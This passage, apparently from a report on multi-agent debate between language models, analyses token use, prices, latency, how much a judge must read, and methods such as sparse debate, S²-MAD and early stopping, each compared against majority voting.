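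*Cross-Modal Memory Compression for Efficient Multi-Agent Debate* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which three models debating for five rounds with the full history used 59,200 to 78,900 input tokens in total. The formula gives totals of this size for answers of roughly 650 to 850 tokens. The total is spread over fifteen prompts, so each prompt fits in a current model's context window, although Wu and colleagues warn that such debates exceed typical windows. By their formula, the longest prompt contains twelve answers, or about 10,000 tokens, which a current model can easily read. For debates of this size, cost is therefore a bigger constraint than the context window.

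### Two debaters and a judge

A judged debate usually has only two debaters, so the squared term is small. Suppose they speak for three rounds, with speeches of 300 tokens, and reread the debate so far before each speech.

| | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Debaters write six speeches | 1,800 |
| Debaters read the question, three times each | 600 |
| Debaters reread earlier speeches | 3,600 |
| Judge reads the question and all six speeches | 1,900 |
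| Total, without the verdict | 7,900 |

The debaters' rereading uses the most tokens, twice as many as their writing. Ending the debate after the critic's opening statement avoids most of this rereading, and Elasky and colleagues found that nearly all the benefit came from that statement. This shorter format needs only 1,800 tokens: 400 for the proposer, 700 for the critic and 700 for the judge to read.

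Debates use many more tokens when the debaters have to read a long text that is hidden from the judge. The stories that Michael's team used are about 28,000 characters long, or roughly 7,000 tokens. If two model debaters each need the story for three speeches, they read 42,000 tokens of it, more than five times as much as everything in the table. A model judge could read the whole story once, which is only 7,000 tokens. Debate over a long document therefore makes sense only if the judge has a reason not to read it, such as a human judge's limited time.

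### From tokens to money

According to Anthropic's *Pricing* and OpenAI's *Flagship models*, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Because input tokens cost a fifth as much as output tokens, debate compares better with voting when measured in dollars than in tokens.

| Method | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost per question |
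|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 100 | 300 | $0.013 |
| Nine independent answers | 900 | 2,700 | $0.115 |
| Debate, 3 models, 3 rounds | 6,300 | 2,700 | $0.158 |
| Judged debate, 2 debaters, 3 rounds | 6,100 | 1,800 | $0.121 |
| Thirty independent answers | 3,000 | 9,000 | $0.384 |
| Debate, 6 models, 5 rounds | 46,200 | 9,000 | $0.730 |
| The same, full history | 111,000 | 9,000 | $1.248 |

The three-model debate uses 2.5 times as many tokens as nine independent answers but costs only 1.4 times as much. A fair test would therefore compare it with 22 independent answers if the budget is measured in tokens, but with 12 if it is measured in money.

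*Prompt caching* makes rereading cheaper still. The provider stores text it has already processed and charges less when a later prompt begins with the same text. On Fable 5.2, storing text for five minutes costs $10 per million tokens, and each later reading costs $0.20 per million, a fortieth of the normal price. Astra's cached input costs $0.40 per million.

In the six-model debate with full history, the models read 111,000 tokens, of which only 7,300 are new. Sending one model's request slightly before the others in each round lets them reuse the stored text and cuts the cost at Anthropic's prices from $1.25 to about $0.45, not far above the $0.38 for thirty independent answers. This assumes that prompts of this length qualify for caching and that they all begin identically, with any instructions for a particular debater at the end. Mixed teams save less because each different model has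 to process the text itself and cannot share another's cache.

A single debate is cheap by these figures, but the cost adds up when an experiment repeats debates thousands of times. Arcadia Alignment's simulation of training did this and cost about $500 a question.

### Waiting for the previous round

Models can generate independent answers at the same time, but each round of a debate has to wait for the previous one. If every answer takes ten seconds, nine independent answers can arrive after ten seconds, while three rounds of debate take thirty and five rounds take fifty. Each round also lasts until its slowest participant finishes. A judged debate with three rounds takes four steps, including the verdict, if both sides speak at once, or seven if they take turns.

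These figures assume enough hardware to run every answer in parallel. On a fixed set of machines, nine answers share the same processors, which is probably why debate took only 1.6 times as long as voting in Ferreira's comparison. Wu and colleagues ran three small models for five rounds on a single graphics processor and measured 131 to 268 seconds per question. They did not time independent answers on the same machine, so the share of that time due to debate is unknown.

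Customers can shorten the wait with Anthropic's fast mode, which produces output up to 2.5 times as quickly for twice the price. At best, this would cut the three-round debate from thirty seconds to twelve, at a cost of about $0.32. Nine ordinary answers would still be faster and would cost about a third as much.

Discounts for accepting a longer wait also favour voting over debate. Anthropic halves its prices for large batches of requests that can be processed later. OpenAI takes 30 percent off eligible requests that can wait up to two hours and 40 percent off those that can wait up to eight. Independent answers can all go into one batch, but a debate needs a new batch for every round, so three rounds could take six hours with the two-hour option.

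### Ten models revising alone

Models that revise their answers after reading one another's may improve partly because they get another attempt. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, separated the effect of the extra attempt from the effect of reading other answers. In their debates, ten copies of a small model answered a question, and each revised its answer twice after reading shortened versions of the other nine answers. In *self-correction*, each copy also revised twice but saw only its own previous answer. A vote decided the result in both cases.

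The questions were school mathematics problems with unusually large numbers, and difficult exam questions in subjects such as physics, logic and accounting.

| Task | Model | One answer | Debate | Self-correction | Tokens, debate | Tokens, self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6% | 58.8% | 61.0% | 18,240 | 5,396 |
| Maths | Ministral-3-8B | 24.7% | 20.7% | 48.3% | 23,816 | 10,707 |
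| Maths | Llama 3.1 8B | 19.7% | 39.3% | 41.0% | 17,809 | 5,335 |
| Exams | Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3% | 60.7% | 66.7% | 17,401 | 6,170 |
| Exams | Ministral-3-8B | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 28,631 | 12,831 |
| Exams | Llama 3.1 8B | 46.0% | 45.0% | 47.7% | 18,723 | 7,009 |

Self-correction scored higher than debate in all six comparisons, and debate used 2.2 to 3.4 times as many tokens. The two score differences for Llama could be due to chance (p = 0.155 and 0.131). For Qwen on mathematics, the copies wrote about 2,400 tokens under either method, but read 15,812 in debate and 3,060 in self-correction. Debate used 3.4 times as many tokens in total, but would cost 1.9 times as much at the prices above.

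In a third condition, the copies read reasoning about unrelated problems instead of their peers' answers. On mathematics, Qwen did better with this irrelevant text (63.2 percent) than with the debate (58.8 percent, p < 0.001). Bertalanič and Fortuna caution that the unrelated problems may have shown the copies useful arithmetic, but the result still counts against the idea that models benefit from reading arguments about the question.

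The token counts are more dependable than the differences in accuracy. When the experimenters made Qwen's answers more random, the accuracy of self-correction on the exam questions fell from 66.7 to 60.0 percent, slightly below debate at 61.7 percent (p = 0.597), while debate still used three times as many tokens. Except for Qwen on mathematics, each test used only 100 questions, run three times. The p-values appear to be calculated as if repeated runs of a question were separate evidence, which would make them too small.

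Bertalanič and Fortuna also gave a single copy ten times the usual output limit and told it to check its work. On the exam questions, Qwen scored 66.7 percent with 619 tokens, six points higher than with a debate that used 17,401 tokens. Bertalanič and Fortuna describe the longer answers as comparable to debate or better for all the models, but on mathematics Qwen scored 43.5 percent with longer answers and 58.8 percent with debate. The instructions for first answers had asked for no more than four lines, so some of the gain from revision probably came from extra space to reason, which the models could have been given from the start.

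A larger Qwen model, with 32 billion parameters, showed a similar gap on mathematics, scoring 58.6 percent with debate and 63.0 percent with self-correction. The study did not compare either method with thirty independent answers, which would have used the same number of calls.

### When messages crowd out reasoning

One of these results depended heavily on the output limit. An earlier run of the exam questions limited each answer to 350 tokens. After reading its peers' answers, Ministral wrote so much that 82 percent of its final answers were cut off before they reached a conclusion, and debate scored 40.7 percent against 67.0 percent for self-correction. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the gap shrank from 26 points to 3.

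Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, study a related problem, in which reading and reasoning share one fixed budget. If a model has a window of *W* tokens and debates in a group of *n*, the room it has left to reason is

*g* = *W* − *Q* − (*n* − 1)*m* − *c*,

where *m* is the length of each message from another model and *c* is a small overhead. In their experiments, *m* was 320 and *c* was 64. With a window of 2,000 tokens and a question of 128, a model that reads no messages has 1,808 tokens for reasoning. In a group of five it has 528, and in a group of six it has 208.

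The effect of losing that room is abrupt, because a solution that is cut off halfway is usually worth nothing. Nguyen and colleagues limited single models to different lengths and fitted a curve to their accuracy,

accuracy = *p* × *g*ᵏ / (*g*ᵏ + *h*ᵏ),

where *p* is the accuracy with unlimited room, *h* is the room at which the model reaches half of that, and *k* sets how steep the curve is. For Qwen2.5-7B on school mathematics, *p* was 87.4 percent, *h* was 256 tokens and *k* was 6.9. The curve gives an accuracy of 87 percent with the 528 tokens available in a group of five, but only 17 percent with the 208 available in a group of six. A sixth voter cannot make up for that.

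They then compared debate with a majority vote across 980 combinations of five models, four sets of questions, seven window sizes and groups of two to eight. The vote was at least as accurate as debate in 93 percent of the combinations. The vote was significantly more accurate in 57 percent and debate was significantly more accurate in 0.5 percent, with no clear difference in the rest.

The 93 percent figure makes debate look worse than it should, because many of the combinations are poor choices, such as eight models in a window of 1,200 tokens. Averaged over all combinations, the vote scored 69.3 percent and debate 55.0 percent. At the best group size for debate in each window, the vote scored 69.4 percent and debate 67.8 percent. The gap also depended on the size of the window. At 1,200 tokens, the vote led by 42 points. For Qwen on school mathematics, with each method at its best group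 size, the difference was within the margin of error from 6,000 to 32,000 tokens.

With a wide context window, reading another model's answer doesn't reduce the room for reasoning, but debate helps only if reading also improves accuracy. In four tests, Nguyen and colleagues gave models the same room to reason with and without another model's answer. Reading the answer raised accuracy by 2 to 4 points for one model and lowered it by a similar amount for another. They attribute most of debate's advantage over a single answer to the final vote. Debate beat one model with a very large token allowance by up to 10 points, but that model usually stopped after a few hundred tokens, and a vote alone produced the same gain.

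How far this applies to current systems depends on where the limit comes from. The largest model in the study had 12 billion parameters and wrote solutions a few hundred tokens long, whereas Claude Fable 5.2 has a context window of a million tokens. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the effect disappears if reading does not reduce the room for reasoning. It could still appear in long debates between models that reason for many thousands of tokens, or when a developer caps the total number of tokens per question. But such a cap counts reading and writing equally, while at current prices writing a token costs five times as much as reading one, and 100 to 200 times as much as reading one from a cache.

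### When the cost matters little

The price of the tokens hardly matters for a rare question with a lot at stake. Suppose a wrong answer would cost a company $10,000. The six-model debate with full history costs $0.86 more than thirty independent answers, so it pays for itself if it raises the chance of a right answer by even 0.01 percentage points. A service that answers a million questions a day would pay an extra $860,000 a day.

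Paying for more votes also gains little once the models share the same mistakes. At a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand answers are worth no more than two independent ones. Someone who can afford a thousand answers should therefore judge debate by whether it finds errors that no number of votes would reveal, rather than by whether it uses more tokens than a vote. A large budget does not help if the debate makes the answer worse, as it did for Ministral on mathematics.

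With a human judge, the tokens are a small part of the cost. The six speeches and the question in the earlier example total about 1,400 words, which take about six minutes to read. If the judge earns $60 an hour, that reading costs $6, about fifty times as much as the tokens.

Reading also becomes a minor expense when models reason at length in private and share only short answers. Suppose three models each reason for 5,000 tokens before writing a 300-token answer in each of three rounds. The debate then costs $1.96, about 2 percent more than the $1.92 for nine independent answers. The delay does not shrink in the same way, because every model has to finish reasoning before the next round can start.

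## How much of a debate must the judge read?

Most of the text in a debate passes between models, and the judge need not see all of it, so it helps to separate two costs. *Debater cost* is what the models read, write and compute to argue. *Judge cost* is what the judge must read and check before ruling. When the judge is a model, the debaters usually account for most of the total. In Arcadia Alignment's simulation of training, judging cost about $3 a question and the debaters about $500. With a human judge, a three-round debate might use 12 cents' worth of tokens and $6 of the judge's time. A format that used ten times as many tokens would add about a dollar, and would pay for itself if it saved the judge slightly more than a minute.

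### Checking one step out of a million

In February 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a measure of how much a judge must read. The *debate query complexity* of a yes-or-no question is the smallest number of bits (0s or 1s) the judge must read to be sure of a correct verdict, given the best possible rules and an honest debater who plays perfectly. The judge can read bits of the transcript or of the data the question is about, choosing each bit after seeing the one before. Unread bits don't count, so the transcript can be any length.

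Their main tool is *cross-examination*. As in the group's 2023 protocol, one debater writes out every step of a computation, and the judge checks only the step that the other debater says is wrong. Barnes and Christiano used the same term for questioning an earlier copy of a debater.

In the example of the charity's 1,024 donations, the proposer would write out all 1,023 subtotals at once, from the grand total down to the sums of neighbouring pairs. If the grand total is false, at least one subtotal is not the sum of its two parts. The critic names that subtotal, and the judge checks it with one addition. When the debaters halved the list step by step, the judge did ten additions and looked up a donation, but the proposer wrote only 21 numbers.

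The general proof represents a computation as a *circuit* of gates, such as AND and OR, that each turn two bits into one. Suppose the first debater says the circuit outputs 0 and the second says it outputs 1.

1. The first debater writes down the value of every gate.
2. The second debater names one gate whose value does not follow from its two inputs. If the first debater has written 1 for the final gate, the second simply points to that.
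3. The judge reads the number of the gate, its stated value and its two inputs, and checks whether they fit.

If the true output is 1, a first debater who claims it is 0 cannot hide the lie. Changing only the final gate's value to 0 makes it contradict its inputs. Changing one of those inputs as well moves the contradiction back to an earlier gate, and eventually to the original data, which the judge can look up. If the true output is 0, an honest first debater's values are all consistent, so the second debater has no error to point to.

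Naming one of *s* gates takes log₂(*s*) bits. The gate's stated value takes one more bit and its two inputs take two, so the judge reads at most log₂(*s*) + 3 bits. For a circuit of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) gates, the first debater writes over a million values and the judge reads at most 23 bits. Doubling the circuit adds another million values to the transcript and one bit to what the judge reads.

In the game of ANDs and ORs described earlier, the debaters trace the dispute back one gate at a time. For a circuit with a million gates in 1,000 layers, they would write about 1,000 bits, and the judge would read all of them. Cross-examination cuts the judge's reading to 23 bits by having the debaters write a transcript about a thousand times longer.

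This can be a good trade when the judge is a person. If each of the 1,048,576 values took one token, writing them would cost about $42 at Claude Fable 5.2's prices, and having the critic read them would cost another $8. A person who read each value as quickly as a word would need about 75 hours, which would cost $4,500 at $60 an hour.

### Every problem that debate can decide

The main theorem extends this result to every problem that efficient debate can decide. For each, the number of bits the judge must read grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the question's length. These problems form the class PSPACE/poly, which extends PSPACE by also allowing the judge a fixed sheet of hints for each question length.

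The proof applies cross-examination to the judge's own computation. An efficient debate ends with the judge running a program of manageable length on the transcript. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add a stage in which one debater writes out every step of that program and the other points to a step it claims is wrong. A new judge checks that step without running the program.

They conclude that a question with a million bits of data needs only "around 20 queries", however hard the problem is. This is too optimistic, because the number also depends on the length of the judge's program. If the program needs *n*² gates for a question of *n* bits, their formula implies that the judge must read 43 bits for a million-bit question. With *n*³ gates, the judge must read 63. The judge still reads very little, but with *n*² gates the debater must write out a trillion values, which would cost about $40 million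 at one token each.

The judge must read at least 20 bits for any question of this length whose answer can depend on every bit of its data. A judge who looks up only 19 bits, choosing each after seeing the last, can reach at most 524,288 different places across all possible debates. Nearly half of the data could then never affect the verdict, even though changing it might change the right answer. Letting the judge choose lookups at random and be wrong up to a third of the time lowers the minimum by at most about three bits.

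No method can therefore do much better than cross-examination on problems with small circuits. It is hard to establish whether some problems in NP require the judge to read noticeably more than the minimum. Proving that one of them requires even six extra bits would also prove that it needs at least eight gates for every bit of data, and the best comparable result that Brown-Cohen's group could cite was about five gates per bit.

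### Bits are not paragraphs

The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power because it starts from a debate in which both sides already play perfectly, which may be far beyond any real model. Cross-examination alone does not need such debaters, since a critic can find the bad gate by rechecking each one. With more realistic debaters, the judge has more to do, because the protocol that Li and colleagues designed for stable arguments has to be repeated, and each repetition can end in another human judgement.

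The judge must also never be wrong about the step it checks. That requirement is reasonable for an AND gate, but not for a claim such as "this study's control group was adequate". Suppose a judge misjudges only one kind of step, which makes up one in 100,000 steps. A sound argument of a million steps then contains about ten that the judge would wrongly reject, and a dishonest critic needs to find only one. Writing out an argument in more steps leaves the judge less to read but gives the critic more chances to exploit the judge's errors.

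Measuring the judge's reading in bits is also a problem. Twenty of the 23 bits only identify which gate to look at, and a person would read them as a number of up to seven digits. The result is useful because the judge makes one small decision, however long the computation is. How much time this saves depends on how long the decision takes. A 100-word critique is roughly 4,800 bits of ordinary computer text, and the judge may need to read several earlier paragraphs to understand it.

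People's reasoning also cannot be written out as a circuit, so the debaters could not apply the main theorem to a human judge. Language models pose a similar problem because their calculations, though simple, are far too many to write out, and debaters may not have access to them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list such opaque judges among their open problems, along with debaters of limited ability and whether debates between real models follow the logarithmic pattern.

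### Judges still read the whole transcript

Khan and colleagues note that the 2018 proposal asks the judge to rule on only one part of the argument, whereas their own judges read the full debate. Michael and colleagues recommend that judges base their decisions on the entire transcript. One reason is that real debaters make mistakes. One bad step invalidates a proof, but Michael's group did not tell judges to rule against anyone caught in a false statement, because an honest debater might have misread the story. In 8 percent of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had made a false statement that was discovered. If one error does not decide the debate, the judge has to weigh it against everything else in the transcript.

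Experimenters instead keep the transcript short. In Michael's study, the average session was about 1,000 words, and debates were about two-thirds the length of consultancies. Carro and colleagues limited each speech to 100 words to hold people's attention, so a three-round debate had at most about 600 words.

Length limits also reduce judges' bias towards longer arguments. When Khan and colleagues told debaters to write 100, 200 or 300 words, the model judge preferred the longer arguments. They then asked for 100 words and rejected any argument shorter than 70 or longer than 150. Human judges may share this bias. In Liu and colleagues' detective-story debates, making one side wordier moved verdicts towards it by an estimated 11 percentage points, although this result was not statistically significant on its own.

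A judge with less to read may still miss important arguments. In 38 percent of the debates that judges got wrong in Michael and colleagues' study, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest side. A model judge that writes less may also be judging less carefully. When Kenton and colleagues trained a model without a critic, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 as they became more superficial.

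Khan and colleagues found that people were equally accurate whether they questioned the debaters during the debate or only read a finished transcript. A human judge may therefore not need to be present while the models argue, at least when the debaters can quote from a text the judge can't see.

### How long people take

Few studies report how long judging takes, and their figures cover different activities.

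| Study | What the judge did | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues | Read the opening arguments and excerpts, then the replies | Median of 73 seconds, then 56 more |
| Rahman and colleagues | Followed three rounds, asked questions and explained the verdict | About 11 minutes on average |
| Liu and colleagues | Did a practice round, read six speeches and answered questionnaires | 15 minutes expected |

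The times from Parrish and colleagues come from a trial run of their two-turn experiment and cover the better half of 32 judges. Some of these judges saw only the excerpts, so reading the arguments as well probably took longer. The judges then spent a median of 117 seconds with the passage, about as long as they had spent reading the excerpts and any arguments. In the main experiment, the arguments did not make judges more accurate.

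Rahman and colleagues report an average of 11 minutes per verdict across debates and consultancies. At $60 an hour, each verdict would cost $11. At that average, their 896 sessions would take about 164 hours, and a developer who wanted 100,000 human verdicts for training would need more than 18,000 hours.

Not every session produces a usable verdict. Carro and colleagues recruited about 690 people but kept only 507 responses, after removing people who failed an attention check or finished too quickly, and some others to balance the groups. They paid judges an average of about £17 an hour, but that rate doesn't account for recruiting over a third more people than they kept. Liu and colleagues excluded 31 of 400 people, some for reading faster than 400 words a minute.

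None of these studies timed judges who saw only the disputed step and the context needed to understand it. Comparing such judges with judges who read the full transcript would show how much of the theoretical saving remains when the steps are written in ordinary language, and whether judges who read less are less accurate.

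## Can the communication be cut without losing accuracy?

Debate uses fewer tokens if each model reads fewer answers, the answers are shorter, there are fewer rounds, or fewer questions are debated. The table applies these changes to the earlier example, in which six models debate a 100-token question for five rounds and each answer is 300 tokens long.

| Change to the debate | Tokens per question | Independent answers for the same tokens |
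|---|---|---|
| None | 55,200 | 138 |
| Each model reads its own answer and two others | 33,600 | 84 |
| Models read 100-token versions of the answers | 26,400 | 66 |
| Only 30 percent of questions go beyond the first answers | 18,240 | 46 |
| The debate stops after two rounds | 15,600 | 39 |
| Two other answers, two rounds, 30 percent of questions | 4,740 | 12 |

Any one of these changes saves between 39 and 72 percent of the tokens, but the reduced debate still uses as many tokens as dozens of independent answers. A large saving may only mean that the original debate was wasteful, and few studies have compared the reduced debate with a majority vote on the same token budget.

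### Fewer readers for each message

In a sparse debate, each model reads the answers of only a few others, such as its two neighbours in a ring. *Improving Multi-Agent Debate with Sparse Communication Topology* (2024) reports that sparse debates are about as accurate as full ones, or more accurate, and need much less computation. It also reports that teams of stronger and weaker models do better when the stronger ones have more connections. *GroupDebate* (2024) splits the models into small groups that debate internally and share interim results with the other groups. With six models in two groups of three, each model usually reads three answers instead of six.

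*S²-MAD* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also removes duplicates. In one of its examples, three models count the laundry in a hotel with 80 rooms. Two get 1,200 pieces by nearly identical reasoning, and the third gets 720. In a full debate, the third model would read the same solution twice, and the other two would each read a solution they had already found.

1. The models answer independently, and a program extracts their final answers.
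2. Before each later round, the program passes on only answers that differ from the reader's own, and only one copy of each.
3. A model with nothing new to read skips the round.
4. After two rounds within each group, the groups exchange summaries, which go through the same filter.
5. The debate ends when all the models agree. If they never do, a majority vote decides.

In the hotel example, the filter halves the number of solutions the models read from one another, from six to three.

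The table shows the results for GPT-4, with five models and four rounds. The figures in brackets are thousands of tokens per question.

| Method | School maths | Competition maths | Exam questions | Graduate-level science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 92.8% (0.4) | 73.0% (0.7) | 83.7% (0.4) | 47.2% (2.2) |
| Vote of 40 | 94.3% (15.2) | 81.0% (27.9) | 88.4% (15.4) | 53.0% (90.0) |
| Full debate | 93.3% (50.4) | 78.7% (70.9) | 90.8% (61.7) | 59.7% (109.6) |
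| Sparse debate | 93.0% (24.4) | 79.3% (59.5) | 91.5% (48.2) | 60.7% (97.8) |
| GroupDebate | 94.3% (21.4) | 76.7% (36.8) | 87.8% (25.3) | 62.7% (64.6) |
| S²-MAD | 94.2% (2.8) | 77.3% (11.2) | 88.1% (4.7) | 60.8% (27.1) |

The best-known result for S²-MAD, a saving of 94.5 percent of tokens, comes from the school mathematics problems. Five first answers to such a problem take about 1,900 tokens, so fewer than 900 of the 2,780 tokens were used for debating. On these easy problems, S²-MAD was therefore little more than a vote of five with an occasional debate. Zeng and colleagues compared it with a vote of forty, which also uses many tokens, but not with a vote of five or seven. On the exam questions, S²-MAD saved 92 percent but was 2.7 points less accurate than full debate.

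The graduate-level science questions are better evidence for debate. On these, S²-MAD beat the vote of forty by 7.8 points with less than a third of the tokens. It also beat the vote with GPT-3.5 (43.8 percent against 32.0) and Llama 3.1 8B (39.0 against 33.5). A larger vote probably would not close gaps of this size. On competition mathematics, however, the vote beat S²-MAD by 3.7 points with GPT-4 and by 7.9 with GPT-3.5.

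Removing duplicates also seems to remove some useful information, because a model that receives one copy of each answer gets no indication of how many other models gave it. When Zeng and colleagues switched off the filter in a test with GPT-3.5 on school mathematics, accuracy rose from 85.6 to 87.6 percent, while token use rose from 4,700 to 13,400.

*SVR-MAD* (Jiang, Shahout and colleagues, 2026) chooses which models read other models' solutions according to how well their own answers withstand criticism. It starts with six independent answers and a confidence score for each. The model with the highest score reads solutions from two or three models that disagree with it, one at a time. Its *survival rate* is the number of times it keeps its answer, minus the number of times it changes it, divided by the number of challenges. If it keeps its answer every time, the system accepts that answer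 and stops. Otherwise its score falls, and the model that now has the highest score faces the next challenges. If the budget runs out, a majority vote decides.

The tests used Olympiad mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. The figures in brackets are again in thousands of tokens.

| Model and task | Vote of six | Most accurate rival debate | SVR-MAD |
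|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, Olympiad | 36.7% (45.4) | 42.1% (131.4) | 42.8% (82.1) |
| GPT-OSS-120B, Last Exam | 13.9% (14.1) | 21.0% (67.7) | 21.4% (39.1) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, Olympiad | 31.8% (20.2) | 40.1% (234.6) | 41.5% (91.7) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, Last Exam | 14.1% (9.8) | 16.7% (71.7) | 16.7% (30.3) |

SVR-MAD used 38 to 61 percent fewer tokens than the most accurate rival, which was S²-MAD in three tests and GroupDebate in the fourth. The experiment did not include full debate. SVR-MAD also beat the vote by 2.6 to 9.7 points, but the vote had only six answers, and the tokens SVR-MAD used were enough for 11 to 27. The experimenters also left out every question on which all six first answers agreed. A vote and a debate would usually give the same result on those questions, so the lead would be smaller on a complete set.

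Even with more votes, voting might still have done worse on questions where only a minority of answers were right. On Olympiad problems that only one of the six models had solved at first, the model with the highest survival rate was right 47 to 49 percent of the time, while the most confident model was right at most 34 percent of the time. Whether a model keeps its answer under challenge therefore seems to provide information that counting answers does not, although a model that rarely changes its answer can also keep a wrong one.

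Selecting readers carefully has not always improved accuracy. In *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) had eight copies of GPT-4o-mini debate for 14 rounds on five sets of questions, with each copy reading two others. Average accuracy was 76.3 percent both with fixed neighbours and with connections that a program had learned from practice questions. It was 76.9 percent when each copy got two new readers at random each round. All three methods used about 57,000 tokens per question. Random selection is therefore a sensible baseline for more complicated schemes, although this experiment did not include SVR-MAD.

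### Shorter messages

*Memory masking* hides some of the previous round's answers before the models write new ones. Tian and colleagues tried two ways of choosing which answers to hide. In one, the model marks each answer as right, wrong or uncertain. This usually made the debate 13 to 41 percent more expensive, and 66 percent more expensive in one test, because the model has to read all the answers an extra time to mark them.

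The other way keeps only the answer with the lowest *perplexity*, a measure of how improbable a piece of text is under a model. With three models and two rounds, each model reads one answer in the second round instead of three, and the earlier formula gives 3,300 tokens instead of 5,100. The predicted reduction of 35 percent is close to the measured reduction of about 30 percent, but the debate still uses more tokens than six independent answers.

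The effect on accuracy varied. With a Qwen model specialised in mathematics, perplexity masking raised accuracy on competition problems from 71.2 to 80.2 percent. But a vote of six scored 82.0 percent with less than half the tokens of the full debate, so masking mostly recovered accuracy that had been lost in the debate. With the larger QwQ-32B, masking lowered accuracy on the same kind of problem from 79.2 to 75.0 percent.

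DebateOCR, the system that Wu and colleagues built, turns the earlier answers in a debate into an image, with labels for each speaker and round. Image encoders then reduce the image to 256 *vision tokens*, the units in which such models read pictures, however much text it contains. A small adapter converts these tokens into a form that the debating model can use. The adapter has to be trained once for each model, on reading text from images.

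In five-round debates between three models on school mathematics, DebateOCR cut the input for InternVL-8B, a small open model, from 59,200 to 4,500 tokens and the time from 146 to 65 seconds. Summarising the history after each round cut the input by 70 percent, but took slightly longer than the full debate because a model had to write the summaries. Across four small models and three sets of questions, DebateOCR was 0.7 to 4.4 points more accurate than debate with the full text.

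The 92 percent saving applies only to input, since the models still write fifteen answers. If each answer is about 650 tokens, the cost per question at Claude Fable 5.2's prices would fall from about 86 cents to 43 cents. Prompt caching would cut the cost of the ordinary debate to about 48 cents without any images, if every prompt qualifies. DebateOCR also needs access to the model's internals, which customers of closed models do not have.

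The gains in accuracy are doubtful. In at least one test, the full text no longer fitted in the model's context window by the last round, so the ordinary debate ran on a shortened history. Another test reduced each image to 16 vision tokens, which made the text hard to read, but accuracy on competition mathematics was only about five points lower than with 1,024, so the models may not have needed much of the history. The scores are also inconsistent: what appears to be the same set-up has an accuracy of 46.8 percent in one table and 76.3 percent in another. Wu and colleagues did not compare DebateOCR with a majority vote.

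### Fewer rounds

The simplest way to cut communication is to stop the debate early. When Wang and colleagues ended their random-reader debates after three rounds instead of fourteen, token use fell from 57,400 to 12,400 and average accuracy rose slightly to 77.3 percent. A more elaborate rule, which ended the debate once the majority answer had settled and disagreement had fallen, gave 77.2 percent accuracy with 18,600 tokens.

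This fits the earlier findings that most of the gain comes from the first exchange and that a single critique worked about as well as a longer one in judged debate. It also seems to hold for a newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna, which scored higher on all three sets of questions when it stopped at round three. GPT-4.1 was an exception on school mathematics, where stopping early lowered its accuracy from 96.0 to 91.3 percent.

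However, fourteen rounds is an excessive baseline, and Wang's group did not report a vote on the first answers. Their results show that eleven of the rounds were mostly unnecessary, but not whether the other two exchanges were worth having.

*HCP-MAD* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) instead varies the length of the debate with the question. It begins with two different models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5-32B, and stops if their first answers agree. Otherwise, they criticise each other's reasoning until they agree, reach a limit, or get stuck. They count as stuck if they swap answers twice in a row, or if both keep their own answers for two rounds. A larger group then votes. Some of its members answer from scratch, and others read a summary of the debate first.

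On a broad set of exam questions, most of the work ended at the first step.

| Where the question was settled | Share of questions | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers agreed | 80.1% | 92.2% | 980 |
| Debate between two models | 14.3% | 64.3% | 5,695 |
| Vote by the larger group | 5.6% | 62.2% | 6,736 |
| All questions | 100% | 86.3% | 1,977 |

Across six sets of questions, HCP-MAD averaged 82.5 percent accuracy with 2,137 tokens. Full debate between copies of the Qwen model averaged 79.0 percent with 6,111 tokens, and a majority vote by the same model averaged 78.1 percent with 1,376. HCP-MAD was the most accurate of the three and used 65 percent fewer tokens than full debate, but about one and a half times as many as the vote.

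Much of the improvement came from combining different models. When both debaters were copies of one model, accuracy on the exam questions fell from 86.3 to 82.8 percent, almost the same as a vote among the Qwen model's answers (82.6 percent). The main comparison doesn't include a vote that mixes answers from both models, so it doesn't show how much the debate itself adds.

In a test that partly answers this question, Liu and colleagues removed the debate and sent every disagreement straight to the larger group's vote. Accuracy fell to 83.6 percent on the exam questions but rose slightly on graduate-level science, from 54.0 to 54.5 percent, so debate seems to have helped only on the easier set. The test on exam questions reportedly used 6,609 tokens per question, which is hard to explain. That figure implies roughly 29,000 tokens for each disputed question, more than four times as many as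 the complete system used, even though the complete system also held a debate before the vote.

### Fewer debates

A system can also collect a few independent answers and start a debate only if they disagree. Suppose three samples from a model agree on 70 percent of questions, and the rest go to a three-round debate. With a question of 100 tokens and answers of 300, the three samples cost 1,200 tokens. A full debate costs 9,000, including those first answers. The average cost per question is

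0.7 × 1,200 + 0.3 × 9,000 = 3,540 tokens.

This is 61 percent less than debating every question, and about the same as taking nine independent answers every time (3,600). But voting can stop early too. If six more samples settle the disputed questions, the average is

0.7 × 1,200 + 0.3 × 3,600 = 1,920 tokens.

At current prices, selective debate would cost 7.4 cents per question and selective voting 6.1 cents. Most of the saving comes from stopping when the samples agree, which requires no debate. To justify the extra cost, debate has to be more accurate than six more votes on the disputed questions. Even a five-point advantage on those questions would raise overall accuracy by only 1.5 points.

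Selective debate also assumes that disagreement identifies the questions on which debate helps. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi, 2026) tested this with two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3 8B, on 300 questions that require combining facts from several passages. It compared a vote of three with a debate between two copies of the model, with a moderator. Both methods had a limit of 960 output tokens, although debate used far more of its allowance. Llama scored 40.3 percent with the vote and 43.7 percent with debate, while Ministral scored 49.0 percent with the vote and 47.0 percent with debate.

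The table shows when debate changed the result for Llama.

| Llama's three samples | Questions | Debate corrected a wrong vote | Debate overturned a right vote |
|---|---|---|---|
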